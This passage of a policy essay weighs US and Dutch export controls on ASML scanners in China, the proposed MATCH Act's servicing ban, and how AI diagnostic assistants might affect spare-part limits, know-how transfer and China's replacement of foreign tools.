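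A ban on new sales would not affect machines already in China. Fedasiuk and Torres write that these need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site. They want the Netherlands to end the servicing of any machine capable of advanced work, whoever owns it, so that fabs missing from the official lists get no help either. Chris McGuire similarly told Congress in 2025 that allied tools, components and servicing were the main gap in the controls.

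ChinaTalk mentions experts who expect the machines to stop within a year without ASML's support, and IO+ reports that yields would degrade within 12 to 18 months. As far as is publicly known, no large fleet of ASML scanners has gone without that support, so both estimates are untested.

The decline could also be slower. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers for China locally and subcontract some of the work to Chinese firms, according to ChinaTalk. If the vendors left, these engineers would stay, and the fabs could hire them. The 2022 rule, by contrast, applied to Americans, many of whom left China. A servicing ban would therefore remove the vendors' parts, software and private data but leave most of the engineers' practised judgement. Some specialised work would suffer more, because ASML sends engineers from the Netherlands to do it.

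In the same article, the writer had Claude Opus 4.8 analyse the bill and found the analysis competent, but it lacked what people in government and the chip industry had explained in conversation about how servicing works. One writer's verdict on one model is weak evidence, but Collins and Thorne would predict this kind of gap.

Parts are harder to replace. A scanner's laser wears out, and its main suppliers are Cymer and the Japanese firm Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk finds it unclear whether they could still deliver lasers if ASML could not service the machines. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply them instead, and unauthorised suppliers already copy many parts.

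An example with invented numbers shows how parts limit what an assistant can do. Suppose each scanner stops once a month. Four stoppages in five need only a diagnosis and an adjustment, which the fab's engineers can manage, and the fifth needs a part that only the vendor makes. Without any such parts, the chance that a scanner is still running after a year is

0.8¹² ≈ 7%

An assistant that diagnosed every fault correctly would not change this figure. If stockpiles, dealers and Chinese suppliers can provide 90% of the parts, only one stoppage in 50 is fatal, and the chance rises to 78%.

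Good diagnosis would still make the stock of parts last longer. Engineers who are unsure what is wrong often replace parts until the fault disappears. If they use 1.5 parts per repair, a stock of 300 lasts for 200 repairs. If an assistant cuts this to 1.1, the same stock lasts for about 270.

Better assistants would therefore weaken, but not remove, the argument that ending servicing would stop China's scanners. Supporters could reply that Congress should act now, while assistants still have trouble finding causes. But the April version of the bill would stay in force for five years, so its effect would depend mostly on the assistants that fabs have in the late 2020s.

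### The 350 machines

The lithography engineer who writes as @lithos_graphein and reports 30 years in the field argues nearly the opposite. The engineer estimates that China has about 350 advanced scanners, worth more than $25 billion. ASML controls what happens inside them through its service contract. If ASML had to leave, the fabs would turn to a local firm such as Shanghai Aishengna, which could repair the machines, take them apart and study them.

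The most valuable thing it would gain is data. Scanners generate readings that even the fabs running them cannot see, which ASML uses to improve its designs. On this account, a Chinese toolmaker with the same data could learn how ASML develops its machines and eventually build the scanners that the controls withhold. The engineer calls this an "irreversible catastrophe" for Washington.

The argument fits much of the evidence about how know-how spreads. The Bucy task force ranked channels highly when they gave a learner repeated contact with a working technology. Maintaining hundreds of scanners for years would provide a great deal of that contact, and it would also put many records in one place. A single company servicing all 350 would see the once-in-a-century fault described earlier three or four times a year, around a third as often as a vendor with a thousand machines.

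However, several steps in the argument are uncertain. Chinese engineers can already open ASML machines, and the Shenzhen team salvaged components from older ones, so ASML's departure would only make this easier and more systematic. To get the hidden data, a local firm would still have to get past whatever protection ASML uses or fit its own sensors, and the readings would show how a lens behaves but not how Zeiss made it. The fabs would also be reluctant to let anyone dismantle a working scanner that they could not replace.

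Good AI assistants would make the 350-machine argument stronger. A model could compare readings from hundreds of scanners with the repairs that followed, and find patterns that no engineer has described. Learning from data helps most when records are plentiful and experts are few. A ban would also give the fabs a reason to record every repair in detail, which they have less need to do while ASML's engineers make the repairs.

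@lithos_graphein would prefer that ASML keep selling some machines to China. The engineer argues that Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's but cannot get into advanced fabs, because whoever controls the scanner specification controls the market. ASML's sales to China would therefore block Chinese rivals too. The engineer adds that "time is Washington's friend", because the chips China makes with its present scanners would gradually become obsolete.

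Fedasiuk and Torres are more worried about the next few years. They expect China's existing scanners to be able to print the 1.6 million processor dies that Huawei wants for its AI chips in 2026. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how hard scanners are to copy, and partly about which period matters more. Someone who thinks the balance of power in AI will be settled by 2030 might accept a stronger Chinese lithography industry in 2035 in exchange for fewer Chinese AI chips now, but someone who expects a longer contest would not.

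### Whether controls speed up replacement

Many critics argue more broadly that controls push China to replace foreign machines sooner than it otherwise would. A new toolmaker has trouble catching up because it needs customers who will run its early machines in production and report what goes wrong, and fabs normally buy the best machine available. Controls give Chinese toolmakers those customers by keeping Chinese fabs from buying foreign machines.

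The usual example is Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up that built an immersion DUV scanner for 28 nm chips. SMIC began testing the scanner in 2025. Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC has been trying it on 7 nm chips, and possibly 5 nm ones, with multipatterning. SMIC would have had much less reason to spend production time on an unproven scanner if it could buy any ASML machine it wanted.

The example does not show how much time the controls saved Yuliangsheng, because China wanted its own scanners long before 2022. Its failed attempts go back nearly two decades, according to @lithos_graphein. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out. If he is right, continued sales would help China make chips in the meantime but would not stop it from replacing ASML.

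@lithos_graphein also rejects estimates that China will make the restricted scanners by 2030, citing Nikon's failure. But Nikon has to compete for customers who can choose ASML. A Chinese toolmaker would not face that competition if the MATCH Act passed, which is why the engineer opposes the bill. Nikon's failure is therefore better evidence of what happens if ASML stays than if it leaves.

The answer also depends on the kind of machine. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the standard needed for advanced chips, although they may be slower and their makers could not quickly supply enough to replace a whole fleet. A ban on servicing Tokyo Electron's machines might mostly lead chipmakers to buy Chinese ones sooner. In lithography, ChinaTalk finds no clear substitute for ASML's machines and says that losing them could halt advanced chipmaking in China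 for some years.

AI assistants are likely to help more with Chinese machines than with foreign ones, because a toolmaker such as Yuliangsheng can give them its private data, and its engineers can inspect any part and change the design. Assistants that are good at diagnosis would shorten the period in which a new Chinese machine is too unreliable to use, which would strengthen the claim that controls speed up the replacement of foreign machines. They would help less with supplying precise lenses and lasers.

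### Which part takes longest

How much time an assistant saves overall depends on what else China is waiting for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China needs six years to make the machines and parts for some advanced process and four years to acquire the know-how to run them well. An assistant halves the four years to two. If M is the time for machines and parts, K the time for know-how, and s the number of years before work on know-how can begin, then

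total time = the larger of M and s + K

The table gives the total in four cases.

| When work on know-how begins | Years for machines and parts | Total without the assistant | Total with it | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the machines are finished | 6 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Four years in, once a prototype runs | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| At the start | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| At the start | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

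If engineers start learning when work on the machines and parts begins, the assistant saves time only when the machines and parts are ready in less than four years. Otherwise, engineers who learn faster just wait longer for equipment to work on.

Chinese fabs that use foreign scanners already have the machines, so what they still lack is mostly know-how, and a good assistant could save them nearly the full amount for as long as the parts last. The second row best fits a new Chinese scanner, since engineers can practise on a prototype before its makers finish the production model. The early nuclear programmes probably resembled the third row, because the plants took so long to build.

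The example also separates machines from know-how too cleanly, because making components such as EUV mirrors itself takes know-how. If an assistant cut both periods by a quarter, ten years would fall to seven and a half, a larger saving than halving the know-how period alone. Arriving two years earlier would narrow China's lag by roughly one generation.

### Options for control policy

If assistants become good at diagnosis, governments would do better to rely on controlling machines, parts and private data than on withholding advice. The April version of the MATCH Act already moves in this direction by requiring officials to consider components such as optics, lasers, light sources and the chucks that hold a wafer in place. But parts are easier to smuggle than whole scanners. Fedasiuk and Torres concede that a buyer might collect restricted components through other countries and assemble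 them, though they think this is much harder than buying a complete machine. Controls on parts also give Chinese suppliers such as RSLaser a protected market. Withholding advice would still have some value, because ASML's specialists could diagnose a rare fault by telephone that neither an assistant nor a local engineer had seen.

Governments could also ask toolmakers to protect their service records. A Chinese fab that hires a vendor engineer gains one person's experience, but a fab that gets a copy of the vendor's fault database, or of an assistant trained on it, gains the experience of every engineer who contributed and can share it with any other fab. Toolmakers could keep the database outside China, show local staff only the records for the machine they are servicing, and keep their most capable assistants away from restricted fabs.

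This would slow repairs for lawful customers, including foreign-owned fabs in China, and make the vendors' assistants less useful there. It would not cover the records that Chinese fabs write. It also conflicts to some extent with a servicing ban, because ASML controls much of the repair record while it does the repairs, and a Chinese company would start to build its own record once ASML left.

The Dutch preference for case-by-case licences would allow something in between, such as routine maintenance without upgrades. ASML's current arrangement in China is close to this, and it keeps outside observers in the fabs. But it also lets the scanners keep printing advanced chips. Licensing officers would also have to distinguish repairs from upgrades, even though a repaired scanner may well print better than it did before.

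More frequent reviews would help to keep the rules in step with what China can make and what assistants can do. Without them, rules can fall behind, as when officials left some sections of the Pentagon's list of critical technologies unchanged for ten years. The April version of the MATCH Act requires a review every year for five years. The bill would drop some machines from its list once China mass-produced equivalents, but others would stay regardless. The review does not cover AI, though officials could add a question about how much outside help a fab still needs.

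Each review requires expert staff, whom agencies have often lacked, and gives buyers warning. The Netherlands did not extend its controls to some DUV and inspection machines until September 2024, and Fedasiuk and Torres argue that the delay gave Chinese firms two years to stockpile. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC now have enough scanners for three years of expansion. ChinaTalk sees an advantage in the bill because a president could not bargain away controls that Congress had written into law. Frequent changes would also weaken that advantage. Congress could write the controls on machines into the statute and leave the rules on advice to annual review, but it might then be slow to drop controls on machines that China already makes.

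These choices cannot be well informed until someone measures how much AI assistants help trained engineers. A toolmaker could time engineers as they diagnose faults from its archive. A crossover design, in which each engineer diagnoses one fault with the assistant and one without, would keep the trial small. If one engineer's times on similar faults typically vary by about half, and the assistant cuts the average time by a quarter, about 50 engineers would give a four in five chance of detecting the difference.

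The toolmakers would have to supply the records, and they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The results would quickly become outdated as models improved, and a published list of the faults that assistants handle well would be useful to restricted fabs. A government could pay for the trial, choose the faults itself and publish only the overall result. Even a trial as expensive as Active Site's would cost far less than the billions of dollars in sales that ASML could lose under the MATCH Act.
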